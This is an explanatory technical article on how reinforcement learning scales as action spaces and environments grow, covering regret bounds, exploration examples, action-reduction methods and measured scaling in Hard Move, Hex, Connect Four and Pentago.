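# How far reinforcement learning success transfers to larger action spaces and more complex environments

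## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns what to do by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The publisher of Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement learning* (2020), the field's best-known textbook, describes the method as learning by an agent that tries to collect as much reward as possible in a complex and uncertain environment. Games made the method famous. In 2013 researchers used it to train neural networks to play Atari video games, and in 2016 AlphaGo, a program that combined it with search, beat one of the world's best Go players. Developers now use the same family of methods to train language models to do mathematics, write programs and operate computers.

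Those early games had few choices at a time. A chess position has about 35 legal moves and a Go position about 250. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) puts the usual ceiling for earlier successes in complex games at hundreds of actions per decision. A language model picks from more than 100,000 possible word pieces at every step, and a long piece of office work on a computer takes a great many steps. The question is whether the methods still work, and what more they require, when there are far more actions and the environment takes many steps, is partly hidden or is expensive to run. Anyone who forecasts when language models will carry out long tasks as agents has to take some position on this, because such forecasts draw partly on the record in games.

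*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) gives an optimistic answer. It describes OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2. Berner and colleagues hypothesised that their methods can solve any continuous contest between two teams in which one side's gain is the other's loss, provided that hundreds of thousands of copies of the contest can run in parallel. Bakhtin and colleagues were more guarded, pointing out that earlier agents for Diplomacy, StarCraft and Dota had relied on either records of human play or rewards that experts had designed by hand. The two claims are compatible, but the optimistic one depends on demanding conditions. Filing a tax return, for example, doesn't meet them, because it involves no opposing team and nobody can file a return a hundred thousand times with a real tax office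 to see what happens.

### The learning loop

OpenAI's tutorial *Part 1* describes reinforcement learning as a loop between an agent and an environment, which is the game, simulator, website or computer system in which the agent acts. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment then changes and returns a new observation and a reward, a number that rates how good the current state is. An update adjusts the agent so that it takes well-rewarded actions more often. In chess, the observation is the board and the action is a legal move. The reward is usually zero until the game ends, when it is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

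The update changes the policy, the rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation. In modern systems the policy is a neural network; the one that played Dota 2 had about 159 million adjustable parameters. The action space is the set of actions available at one decision, and the branching factor is the average number of legal actions per decision. The branching factor can be well below the number of actions the network can express, because many of those actions are often illegal in a given position.

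An episode, or rollout, is one complete attempt at a task, from the start to the final reward. Its length is the number of decisions the agent makes. Berner and colleagues give lengths of about 80 moves for chess, 150 moves for Go and 20,000 decisions for Dota 2. A Dota 2 game lasts about 45 minutes at 30 frames a second, and the agent acts on every fourth frame.

The agent's goal is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, so that a reward *t* steps away counts for γ^*t* of its face value. The discount factor fixes the reward horizon, which is how far ahead the algorithm counts rewards when it judges an action. Berner and colleagues define it as

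H = T / (1 − γ),

where T is the game time that one step takes. With T at 0.133 seconds and γ at 0.9993, H comes to about three minutes, or some 1,400 decisions, in a game that lasts 45 minutes. The reward horizon can thus be far shorter than the episode. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the word "horizon" for something else again. Its task time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate. It describes what a model can do after training and has no γ in it.

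A lost game of Dota 2 can end 20,000 decisions with a single bad number, and nothing in the number marks the decisions that lost the game. Working out which earlier actions caused a later reward is credit assignment. The usual tool is the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the return that the policy expects on average from situation *s*, and Q(s, a) the return it expects after taking action *a* there. Suppose that an agent wins half its games from some position, and that a win counts 1 and a loss 0. A move after which it wins 70% of the time has an advantage of 0.2; a move after which it wins 40% has an advantage of −0.1.

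Policy gradient methods raise the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lower that of the rest, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trained OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, is a policy gradient method. So is the algorithm that trained AlphaStar, the StarCraft II agent that Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, and so is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek-AI (2026) uses to train language models in *DeepSeek-V4*. The update rule has changed fairly little between Dota 2 and language models, which makes them worth comparing.

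An update cannot reinforce an action that the agent never takes. Exploration means trying actions whose value is not yet known, and it gets harder as good actions become a smaller share of all actions.

In competitive games, the agent also needs an opponent to train against. In self-play, it learns from games against current or past copies of itself; OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. The opponent improves as the agent does, and no human players are needed. Vinyals and colleagues warn, however, that self-play can cycle among strategies, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

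Board-game programs often add tree search. Before moving, the program simulates possible sequences of moves and replies, then picks the move with the best prospects. Tree search needs a simulator that the program can run forward at will and few enough branches to search. At a depth of three moves, a branching factor of 35 gives about 43,000 sequences, and a branching factor of 250 gives about 16 million. AlphaGo and its successors reduce the work by mainly following branches that the policy rates as promising. With 10^20 actions, a program cannot even list its options for the first move.

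### How many actions

Language models fit the same scheme if each token counts as an action. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model draws each one from a fixed vocabulary. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) point out in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* that the model's last layer scores the entire vocabulary at every step, and that even small models now have vocabularies far larger than the 32,000 or so entries of older designs. The model in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) has a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, and the Qwen3-style models in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) have 151,670.

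| Environment | What counts as one decision | Actions at that decision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | One move | About 35 | Berner and colleagues |
| Go | One move | About 250 | Berner and colleagues |
| Dota 2 | One command to one hero | 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the hero | Berner and colleagues |
| Language model (Solar Open 2) | One token | 196,608 | *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* |
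| Diplomacy | One player's orders to all units for a turn | Often more than 10^20 | Bakhtin and colleagues |
| StarCraft II | One command: what, which units, where and when | About 10^26 | Vinyals and colleagues |

The rows measure slightly different things. The chess and Go figures are average numbers of legal moves. For Dota 2, Berner and colleagues counted the actions available at each step of their two games against the world champions. Each action combines a primary action (move, attack, cast a certain spell), a short delay, a target unit and a position on a small grid. The network can express up to 30 × 4 × 189 × 81 = 1,837,080 such combinations, but on average only 8.1 primary actions were available at a time. The size of the same agent's action space could therefore be given as 8, 80,000 or 1.8 million, depending on what is counted.

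The StarCraft figure is the number of actions the output format permits. It grows exponentially with the size of the army because a command can go to any subset of the player's units. The Diplomacy figure also changes during the game. A player may control up to 17 units with about 26 valid orders each, which gives 26^17, or roughly 10^24, combinations. With four units, a normal number at the start, the same average gives about 460,000.

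### Where one decision ends

A Diplomacy player writes one order for each unit, so a turn can count as a single choice among more than 10^20 actions or as a series of up to 17 choices, with about 26 options for each. Bakhtin and colleagues use a network that produces the orders one at a time.

Text allows the same two descriptions. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a 1,000-token answer is one choice among 10^5,000 possible answers, or 1,000 choices among 10^5 tokens. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the question and on the tokens before it:

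p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Both descriptions apply to the same network with the same behaviour. More generally, a task of *n* small decisions with *b* options each has *b*^*n* possible episodes, however the designer groups the decisions. If the designer groups every *k* decisions into one, the agent chooses among *b*^*k* actions at each of *n*/*k* decisions. Larger groups therefore mean more actions to choose from but shorter episodes.

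OpenAI Five is a small example of dividing a task into fewer decisions with more possible actions at each. The agent acts only on every fourth frame, so a 45-minute game has about 20,000 decisions instead of 81,000. Each action includes a delay of 0 to 3 frames, which sets when the command takes effect. This gives the agent up to four times as many actions to choose from at each decision.

How an action is divided into decisions matters a great deal for engineering, since a network can easily score 26 orders but cannot score 10^20 combinations of orders. It also changes credit assignment, because a finer division spreads credit over more decisions. But it cannot make a rare combination common. Bakhtin and colleagues show a Diplomacy position in which France stands well unless Austria finds one of exactly two actions, and a random draw hits one of them with a probability of about one in a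 million. Supporting orders in Diplomacy often have no effect except in precise combination with others, so an agent that draws its orders one by one gets no sign that it is getting closer to a combination that works.

For the same reason, the raw number of possibilities is a poor measure of difficulty. A chess game of 80 moves with 35 options each has about 10^124 possible sequences, while an answer of 1,000 tokens has 10^5,000 possible versions. This doesn't make a page of text harder to produce than a good game of chess, because almost all of those answers are gibberish, and a model that has learned from text gives them almost no probability.

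### Sources of difficulty

The number of actions is one of several sources of difficulty. "Environment complexity" here means whatever else makes an environment hard. Large action sets tend to occur in environments that are also complex in other ways, so a failure in one of them, or a success that takes very large resources, is not enough to identify the cause.

Long episodes add a difficulty of their own. If any single mistake ruins the attempt, an agent that errs on 1% of its decisions will complete a 100-decision episode 37% of the time and a 1,000-decision episode about once in 23,000 tries. In most environments an agent can recover from some mistakes. A Dota 2 team, for example, can lose a hero and still win. But more errors can accumulate over a longer episode, and the learning algorithm has to consider more decisions that could have caused each success or failure.

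Rewards can be late, rare or both. A reward that arrives only at the end of an episode makes credit assignment hard, even if the agent earns it in half its attempts. If hardly any behaviour earns the reward, exploration is hard, even when the episode is a single decision. Designers can reduce both problems with a shaped reward, which the agent also receives for intermediate achievements. OpenAI Five, for example, received points for gold, experience and damage to enemy buildings. In language-model training, the reward often comes from an automatic check of the result, such as a unit test for a program or a known answer to an arithmetic problem. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. NVIDIA's *Key Terminology* calls the component that scores the rollouts a "verifier".

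The agent may also see only part of the situation, or meet situations that differ widely from one episode to the next. In Dota 2 and StarCraft II each side sees only what lies near its own units and must infer the rest. In Diplomacy all players submit their orders at the same time, so the result of an action depends on choices the agent cannot observe. Berner and colleagues limited the variety in Dota 2 by restricting OpenAI Five to 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

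Sample complexity is the number of interactions with the environment that an algorithm needs to reach a given level of performance. Training takes more time and money as this number grows and as each interaction becomes slower or more expensive. A computer updates a chess board in well under a millisecond. A full training game of Dota 2 could take up to two hours, so OpenAI ran many at once. When an agent must wait for a software build, a human reply or a laboratory result, developers have no comparable way to speed up each attempt, and sometimes they can't copy the environment to run attempts in parallel.

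The last source of difficulty is the prior policy, the policy from which training by reward begins. It may be random, or it may come from human games or text. Vinyals and colleagues first trained AlphaStar to imitate human replays, and DeepSeek-AI fine-tunes each of its specialist models on high-quality examples from a domain such as mathematics or coding before it applies GRPO. Such preparation increases coverage, the probability that the prior policy gives to good behaviour. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the agent needs 1/*p* attempts on average to succeed once, which is a million at *p* = 10^−6 and twenty at *p* = 0.05. The size of the action space affects this number only through *p*. More actions usually mean a smaller *p* for a policy that acts at random, but a policy that has learned from people can have a high *p* even in an enormous action space.

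## What a larger action set costs in theory, and how algorithms reduce the cost

An agent that starts with no knowledge can learn what an action is worth only by taking it, so every additional action adds to the number of trials it needs. The simplest model of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, which has actions and rewards but only one situation. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a gambler in front of a row of A slot machines, each with its own unknown average payout between 0 and 1. In each of T rounds, the gambler plays one machine and sees a noisy payout from that machine only.

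Regret is the total amount the gambler loses by not playing the best machine every time:

Regret(T) = T × r* − [r(a₁) + r(a₂) + … + r(a_T)],

where r* is the average payout of the best machine and r(a_t) that of the machine played in round *t*. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee is of order √(AT). With 10 machines and 10,000 rounds, √(AT) is about 316, or 0.03 per round. With 1,000 machines it is about 3,162, or 0.32 per round. Bringing the average loss down to ε takes about A/ε² rounds, so the experience needed grows in proportion to the number of actions.

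The factor A comes from noise. Suppose one machine pays out with probability 1/2 + Δ and the rest with probability 1/2. The gambler needs about 1/Δ² plays to tell the better machine from an ordinary one, and so about A/Δ² to check all A machines. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) sets Δ to √(A/T), which makes A/Δ² equal to T. The gambler then spends the whole game searching and loses about Δ per round, or √(AT) in total. No algorithm can avoid this loss on every problem, but *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) stresses that this is a worst-case bound and that regret may be low on many other problems.

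The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm comes close to the limit. It adds a bonus to each machine's average payout so far and plays the machine with the highest total. The bonus is proportional to 1/√N(a), where N(a) counts the plays of machine *a*, so the algorithm favours machines it has played less often. An unplayed machine has an infinite bonus, so with 100,000 actions, UCB tries each action once in its first 100,000 rounds. After that, it drops clearly bad actions quickly. Chen and colleagues show that it plays a machine that falls short of the best by Δ only about 1/Δ² times, ignoring logarithms.

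Worst-case regret is also lower when several actions are optimal. If *m* of the A machines are optimal and *m* is small compared with A, the worst-case regret is of order √(AT/*m*), according to *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms* (2026). A set of 100,000 actions with 1,000 optimal ones therefore has about the same worst-case regret as a set of 100 actions with one optimal one. Equally good actions are common on a computer screen, where clicking any pixel of a button has the same effect.

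### Adding states and steps

In most environments the value of an action depends on the state, meaning the situation in which the agent takes it. The basic theory is tabular: the agent keeps a separate entry for every pair of state and action and infers nothing about one pair from another. For this case Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a regret of order

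√(HSAT),

where H is the number of decisions in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the total number of decisions over all episodes. (H is the episode length here. Berner and colleagues use the same letter for the reward horizon.) The proof assumes a reward between 0 and 1 at each step.

Their algorithm extends the idea behind UCB to many states by adding a bonus to the estimated value of each rarely tried state-action pair. A simple bonus, which assumes only that the next state's value lies between 0 and H, gives a regret of order H√(SAT). A bonus based on how much the estimated values of the next states vary reduces the factor H to √H. The result matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors, but only if T ≥ H³S³A and SA ≥ H. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 decisions per episode, the first condition requires at least 10^16 decisions. Chen and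 colleagues present later algorithms that reach the optimal rate without needing so many decisions first.

Regret also determines how many episodes an agent needs before it can settle on one good policy. Chen and colleagues treat a slightly harder problem, in which the environment may follow different rules at each step of the episode. To come within ε of the best possible return, the agent then needs on the order of

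SAH³/ε²

episodes. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 10 decisions per episode and ε = 1, which is a tenth of the maximum return, the formula gives 10 million. With 1,000 actions it gives a billion.

These numbers are large, but they grow only in proportion to A. The formula does not include A^H, the number of possible action sequences in an episode, which grows far faster. Avoiding a dependence on A^H takes directed exploration, in which the agent seeks out the situations it has the least data about. Azar and colleagues warn that agents that explore by occasionally picking a random action may take exponentially long to learn.

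### A lock with ten stages

In a simple example, a lock has ten stages with ten buttons at each stage. The right button leads to the next stage, and any other button ends the episode. The agent receives a reward only if it presses the right button at all ten stages.

An agent that presses buttons at random succeeds with probability 10^−10, so its first success takes ten billion episodes on average. Every failure returns zero reward, so a plain policy gradient method learns nothing before then.

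If the agent can see which stage it has reached and remember what happened there, each failed episode rules out one button at one stage. In the next episode, the agent repeats the buttons it knows to be right and then tries a new one at the first unsolved stage. Each stage takes between zero and nine failures, with an average of 4.5, so the agent opens the lock in 46 episodes on average and 91 at worst, which is roughly A × H, or 100.

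A prior policy helps in a different way. If an agent has learned from people to give each right button a probability of 0.5, it succeeds with probability 0.5^10, or about once in 1,024 episodes. The calculation doesn't involve the number of buttons, so the answer is the same with 100,000 buttons per stage. (Coverage plays this role in the theory of language-model training.)

| Average number of episodes to open the lock | 10 buttons, 10 stages | 100,000 buttons, 10 stages | 10 buttons, 100 stages |
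|---|---|---|---|
| Random presses | 10^10 | 10^50 | 10^100 |
| Directed exploration with memory | 46 | About 500,000 | 451 |
| Prior policy, 0.5 on each right button | 1,024 | 1,024 | About 10^30 |
| Prior policy and memory together | 11 | 11 | 101 |

Directed exploration scales well with the number of stages, and the prior policy with the number of buttons. With 100 stages, a prior policy alone must give each correct button a probability of about 0.93 to succeed once in a thousand episodes. An agent that uses both fails only once per stage on average, however many buttons there are.

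Memory helps only if the agent can tell where it is. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) uses a similar lock in a proof about hidden states. When the observations reveal nothing, the best remaining strategy is to guess whole sequences, and the number of attempts needed is again exponential in the number of stages. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an intermediate case, a lock with 10 actions and 100 steps where the agent has to infer its state from noisy observations with many components. Some of the rewards are also misleading. Random search finds the best reward with a probability of 10^−100.

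The amount an agent has to learn also depends on what it treats as a separate situation. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) uses a two-action lock to compare an agent that sees its current position with one that sees only the starting point and its own past actions. On a lock with 20 positions, 20 actions can produce about a million different histories. A tabular learner that keeps a separate entry for each history would have to relearn the correct action for the same 20 positions many times.

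### When one action is informative about others

The bounds so far treat actions as unrelated, which is often too pessimistic. A film service with 100,000 titles doesn't need to show a viewer them all, because their reaction to one thriller is evidence about others. Theorists express this similarity in several ways, each of which replaces the size of the table in the bounds with a smaller number.

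The simplest assumption is linearity, which means that the value of each state-action pair is a weighted sum of *d* known numbers describing that pair, called its features. The weights are unknown but the same for every pair. Without noise, observing the values of *d* pairs with linearly independent feature vectors determines all the weights, and therefore the value of every action, including actions the agent has never tried.

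Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives a rate of d³H⁴/ε² episodes, which does not depend on S or A, for environments in which both the rewards and the changes of state are linear in d features. With 1,000 states, 100,000 actions, 10 decisions per episode and ε = 1, the tabular formula gives 10^11 episodes, while the linear formula with 20 features gives 8 × 10^7. Above about 215 features, the linear formula gives the larger number. Both formulas omit constants, so this threshold is only a rough guide.

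If the linear assumption is weakened, the number of samples needed can depend on the number of actions again. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) summarises the results for V*, the value of each state under the best policy, and Q*, the value of each action in each state under that policy. If both are linear in the features, the number of samples needed is polynomial in *d*, however many actions there are. If only one is linear, efficient learning is possible with a small, fixed number of actions, but the number of samples needed becomes exponential once there are more actions than features.

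Even with enough data, a computer may not be able to find a good policy in a reasonable time. Kane and colleagues prove this with an environment built from a logic puzzle, in which the agent must find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. Each action flips one variable, and the agent receives a large reward for reaching the solution. Both V* and Q* are linear, yet no algorithm can reliably find a good policy in polynomial time unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The original version has three actions per state, but the problem remains hard when Kane and colleagues split each choice into two successive choices between two actions.

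Eluder dimension extends the argument beyond linear functions. It is roughly the length of the longest series of questions in which no answer follows from the earlier ones. *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with Policy Space Generalization* (Mou, Wen and Chen, 2020) applies it to sets of policies, where each question is which of two actions a policy chooses in a given state. One example in the paper is a set of 2^D policies with an eluder dimension of D. For D = 20, this means 20 independent answers are enough to identify the right policy among about a million.

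Mou and colleagues show that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the eluder dimension and the episode length. They assume that the agent has a simulator it can start from any state, that the best policy is unique and belongs to a known set, and that the best action beats the alternatives by a fixed margin. If the set contains every possible policy, their limit on the eluder dimension is S × A² × H, so any reduction in samples comes entirely from ruling out policies in advance. Even for a simple set, such as policies that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, as a single artificial neuron does, the eluder dimension is infinite in the worst case.

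Bellman rank measures how many different ways value estimates can be wrong. A value function predicts the return from the current state and from the next one, and the two predictions should differ by the reward in between. The average mismatches can be arranged in a table, with a row for each policy that could bring the agent to this step and a column for each candidate value function. The Bellman rank is the rank of this table, which is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums can produce all the others. When the rank is low, data from a few policies are enough to identify every wrong candidate. The amount of data needed then doesn't depend on the number of states, but it may still depend on the number of actions. The original algorithm of Jiang and colleagues (2016) tries actions uniformly at random to estimate the mismatches, so the amount of data it needs includes a factor of A.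 Steier describes the Bellman–Eluder dimension, which combines Bellman rank with the eluder dimension, as the broadest of these measures.

None of these guarantees carries over automatically to neural networks. Steier cautions against applying the linear bounds to the features a deep network learns, because rewards and changes of state may not be linear in them. He suggests testing the features by fitting a value function to data from a random policy, then checking whether its errors on new data grow with episode length. If they do, the features are inadequate.

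### Methods that shrink the choice

Practical algorithms rely on the same kinds of structure, usually without a proof that it is present. The simplest method is action masking, which uses the rules of the environment. The network scores every action, and the program sets the scores of illegal actions to minus infinity, which gives them a probability of zero. If 100 of 100,000 actions are legal, the number of episodes in the tabular formula falls by a factor of a thousand. But the program needs a list of legal actions. A game engine can supply one, while a website has no list of the clicks that do something useful. Masking also doesn't remove legal actions that are bad, so it has no effect on the ten-stage lock, where all buttons are legal.

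Many large actions consist of parts that a network can choose in turn, like the orders in Diplomacy. For 17 units with 26 possible orders each, the network then needs only 17 × 26 = 442 scores. Each choice must take the earlier ones into account. If two units should either both go left or both go right, but the network chooses for each independently with equal probability, they will move in different directions half the time. Choosing in turn helps most when each part has some value on its own, and much less with rare combinations such as Diplomacy's supporting orders.

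Another method, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Large Discrete Action Spaces* (Dulac-Arnold et al., 2015), uses similarity between actions. Each action has an embedding, a position in a space of features. The policy network outputs a point in this space, which usually doesn't correspond to any real action. A lookup finds the *k* nearest real actions, and a second network estimates the value of only those *k* instead of every action. The agent takes the one with the highest estimate. The method fails when neighbouring actions have very different effects. For example, an embedding based on wording would probably put "delete the draft" close to "delete the drafts folder".

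The number of features matters too. Zhou and Mannor (2025), in *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space*, consider how many representative actions are needed for every action to be within a distance ε of one. If the actions fill an *n*-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the number grows as (1/ε)^*n*. At ε = 0.1, that is 1,000 representatives in three dimensions and ten billion in ten. Zhou and Mannor avoid this growth by sampling environments from a family of related ones, finding a near-optimal action in each and keeping only those actions. The resulting set contains the actions likely to be needed, but it will sometimes lack the right one for a rare environment.

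*Learn What Not to Learn* (Zahavy et al., 2018) deals with environments where nobody can supply a mask in advance. The experiments use the text adventure Zork, in which many commands make no sense in a given situation and the game's reply shows that a command has failed. A second network learns to predict these failures, and the agent stops considering an action once a UCB-style confidence bound indicates that it is very likely to fail. This approach needs a failure signal separate from the reward, and the agent must make some mistakes before it can learn to avoid them. The method also cannot eliminate commands that are valid but pointless.

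*Growing Action Spaces* (Farquhar et al., 2020) starts with a few coarse actions and adds finer ones during training. In StarCraft battles, large groups of units first share a single command, and smaller groups later receive their own. The value estimate for a new action starts from the estimate for the coarse action it refines, so the agent keeps what it has learned. However, if no coarse action ever earns a reward, the first stage of training produces no useful value estimates for the later stages.

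A larger action set adds branches at every simulated step of a tree search. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of its environment and uses it to search, normally considers all the legal actions. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert et al., 2021) introduced Sampled MuZero, which draws a limited number of actions from its policy, searches only among them and corrects the result for the way it drew them. It can miss a good action if the policy gives that action too low a probability. With 20 draws, the sample includes an action of probability 0.01 about 18% of the time, and an action of probability one in a million about 0.002% of the time.

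*Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka et al., 2022) introduces Gumbel MuZero, which makes better use of a small search budget. It samples distinct actions from the policy and simulates a few continuations of each, then repeatedly drops the worse half and gives the remaining actions more simulations until one is left. If the value estimates are correct, the chosen action is on average at least as good as one drawn from the policy. However, the search only considers actions sampled from the policy. Double-oracle search in Diplomacy addresses this limitation by proposing new actions during training.

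### A measurement from 16 to 1,024 actions

In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Parameterized Action Spaces*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2024) measured how much harder learning becomes as the number of actions grows in one small environment. A parameterised action combines a discrete choice with continuous numbers, as when a robot footballer chooses to kick and also chooses where to aim. Their program, DLPA, learns to predict the next state and reward. Before each move, it samples action sequences, predicts their returns and concentrates its next samples on the better ones. After six rounds, it draws a sequence from the final sampling distribution and takes that sequence's first action.

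In the test environment, Hard Move, the agent must reach a goal point by controlling *n* actuators. Each actuator can be switched on or off, so there are 2^*n* discrete actions, and each action has one continuous parameter. The last column of the table is the number of steps multiplied by the planning time per step.

| Actuators | Discrete actions | Steps to converge | Planning time per step | Total planning time |
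|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 6,000 | 0.17 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 6 | 64 | 8,500 | 0.31 seconds | 43 minutes |
| 8 | 256 | 15,000 | 0.81 seconds | 3.4 hours |
| 10 | 1,024 | 23,000 | 2.85 seconds | 18 hours |

With 64 times as many actions, DLPA needed about 3.8 times as much data. Each doubling of the action set added roughly 25% to the number of steps, whereas under the tabular formula the number would double. But total planning time rose 64-fold, in proportion to the number of actions. This trade-off is worthwhile when environment steps are hard to collect, but not when a fast simulator can generate them with almost no effort.

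The data requirement grew slowly, probably because the 1,024 actions are combinations of ten actuators, so what the agent learns about one combination is likely to help with others. The requirement still grew faster than the number of actuators, since 2.5 times as many actuators took 3.8 times as many steps.

The choice of algorithm also made a large difference. HyAR, which learns an embedding of the actions, ended training with an average score of 6.1 on 16 actions, close to DLPA's 6.3. On 1,024 actions, HyAR fell to −7.1, while DLPA stayed at 6.4, though with a standard deviation of about 10. A variant of PPO scored −31 on 16 actions. DLPA itself scored −37 when Zhang and colleagues gave it one reward predictor instead of two and left the action set unchanged. A small design change could therefore lower the score more than a 64-fold increase in the number of actions.

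Hard Move is a narrow test because it has a single simple goal, DLPA plans only five steps ahead in it, and the scaling result rests on four sizes of action set, with no reported spread for the number of steps. DLPA also outperformed methods that don't learn a model on a simulated football task with episodes about ten times as long, but Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the number of actions there. The Hard Move result is good evidence that data requirements can grow much more slowly than the action set when actions share structure. It doesn't justify extending the curve to 100,000 unrelated actions, or to tasks where a reward arrives only after thousands of steps.

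## Measured scaling with board size, reward horizon and difficulty

Board games require longer plans than Hard Move, and some can be played on boards of several sizes, so researchers can enlarge the problem without changing the rules or the learning algorithm. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) did this with Hex, in which two players take turns placing a stone on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. A board with *n* cells per side has *n*² opening moves. Jones used boards from 3×3 to 9×9, which have between 9 and 81 opening moves.

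### Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9

Jones used AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. AlphaZero starts from random play and learns only by self-play. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. A tree search improves on the suggestions, and the network then trains to predict the search's choices and the winner.

Jones trained about 200 models, the smallest with a single neuron and the largest with eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and played them against each other, with 1,024 games per pair. From the results he calculated each snapshot's Elo rating, a measure of strength in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. He set perfect play at zero using MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. His best agents played as well as MoHex.

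For each amount of training compute, Jones took the highest rating that any model had reached. On a logarithmic scale of compute, this frontier is flat at the level of random play, rises in a straight line and flattens again at perfect play. The fitted line for the rising part is

Elo = 510 × log₁₀(C) − 430 × *n* − 4,400,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. Ten times as much compute therefore adds about 500 Elo on every board. Twice as much adds about 150, enough to win roughly 70% of games against the weaker agent (Jones rounds this to two-thirds). Each extra cell on the side of the board costs 430 Elo. Making up for that takes 10^(430/510), or about 7 times as much compute.

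Going from 3×3 to 9×9 takes six steps, so the compute needed for perfect play rises by a factor of 7^6, about 118,000, while the number of opening moves rises ninefold. The side of the board is the square root of the number of opening moves A, so compute grows like 7^√A. This is slower than exponential growth in A, but it exceeds any fixed power of A once A is large enough. When Jones rated the agents by their games against a single strong opponent, the factor per step was closer to 10, which would make the total about 800,000.

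Beating random play takes much less compute than playing perfectly. Jones writes that the minimum compute for any improvement over random play rises by a factor of 4 with each step up in board size, but the fitted values in his own table imply a factor of about 2. At fixed compute, an agent loses 430 Elo relative to perfect play with each step. Random play also falls by 270 Elo, so the agent has to make up only 160 Elo to keep pace with it. At 510 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, that takes 10^(160/510), or about 2.06, times as much compute. Over six steps, the minimum compute grows about 4,100 times by Jones's stated factor and about 76 times by the factor from his table. By either figure, how much more compute a larger board needs depends heavily on how good the play has to be.

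The 118,000-fold increase can't be attributed to the number of actions alone, because game length and the number of possible positions also grow with the board. A game can last up to 9 moves on the smallest board and 81 on the largest, so the result can come much later. Each cell is empty, black or white, which allows at most 3^9, or about 20,000, positions on the smallest board and 3^81, or about 4 × 10^38, on the largest. If AlphaZero had to learn about every position separately, as in the tabular theory, the experience it needs would grow by a factor of about 10^34. It avoids this because its network generalises between similar positions and its search ignores most lines of play.

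Larger networks probably account for most of the extra compute. Jones used preliminary tests to choose caps on the length of each training run. From the smallest board (3×3) to the largest (9×9), the cap on samples rose fivefold, from 400 million to 2 billion, while the cap on compute rose 100,000-fold. The largest network grew from four layers of two neurons to eight layers of 1,024. These caps suggest that data requirements grew far more slowly than compute, though they don't measure what the agents needed. The data requirement also grew slowly in Hard Move, but there the extra compute went into planning.

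Jones also fitted the frontier to only the smallest boards and compared its predictions with results on larger boards. The error was small from the start and shrank exponentially as he added more boards to the fit. He found no board size or amount of compute at which performance suddenly jumped, as it might if a network learned a key idea. If the trend continued, perfect play on a 19×19 board would need 7^10, or about 280 million, times as much compute as on 9×9. Jones had no perfect opponent for boards that large, and his extrapolation assumes the same game with the same rules.

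Playing well also takes compute after training, because the agent searches for moves during the game. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training compute let the agent play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, and this trade-off held down to the point where it didn't search at all.

### The same algorithm in different games

In Hex, a larger choice of moves always comes with longer games. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, compared Connect Four with Pentago, which has more moves to choose from but shorter games. In Connect Four, a player has at most 7 moves to choose from each turn, and games in their experiments lasted 25.4 turns on average. In Pentago, a player places a stone and then rotates a quarter of the board, which gives up to 288 moves, but games lasted 16.8 turns on average. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero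 agents of many sizes on both games with almost identical settings and rated about 2,000 of them.

Neumann and Gros express playing strength as a number γ, defined so that a player's expected score against an opponent is the player's γ divided by the sum of both players' γ. In both Connect Four and Pentago, strength grew as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.55. An agent with twice its opponent's compute would therefore score about 59% in either game, although Pentago allows up to 41 times as many moves as Connect Four. Strength also grew as a power of network size, with exponents of 0.88 for Connect Four and 0.87 for Pentago.

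For Jones's Hex data, the same formula gives an exponent of about 1.3, so an agent with twice its opponent's compute scores about 71%. Neumann and Gros don't know why Hex differs. They suggest the cause may be the game itself, or that Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider while they changed only the width.

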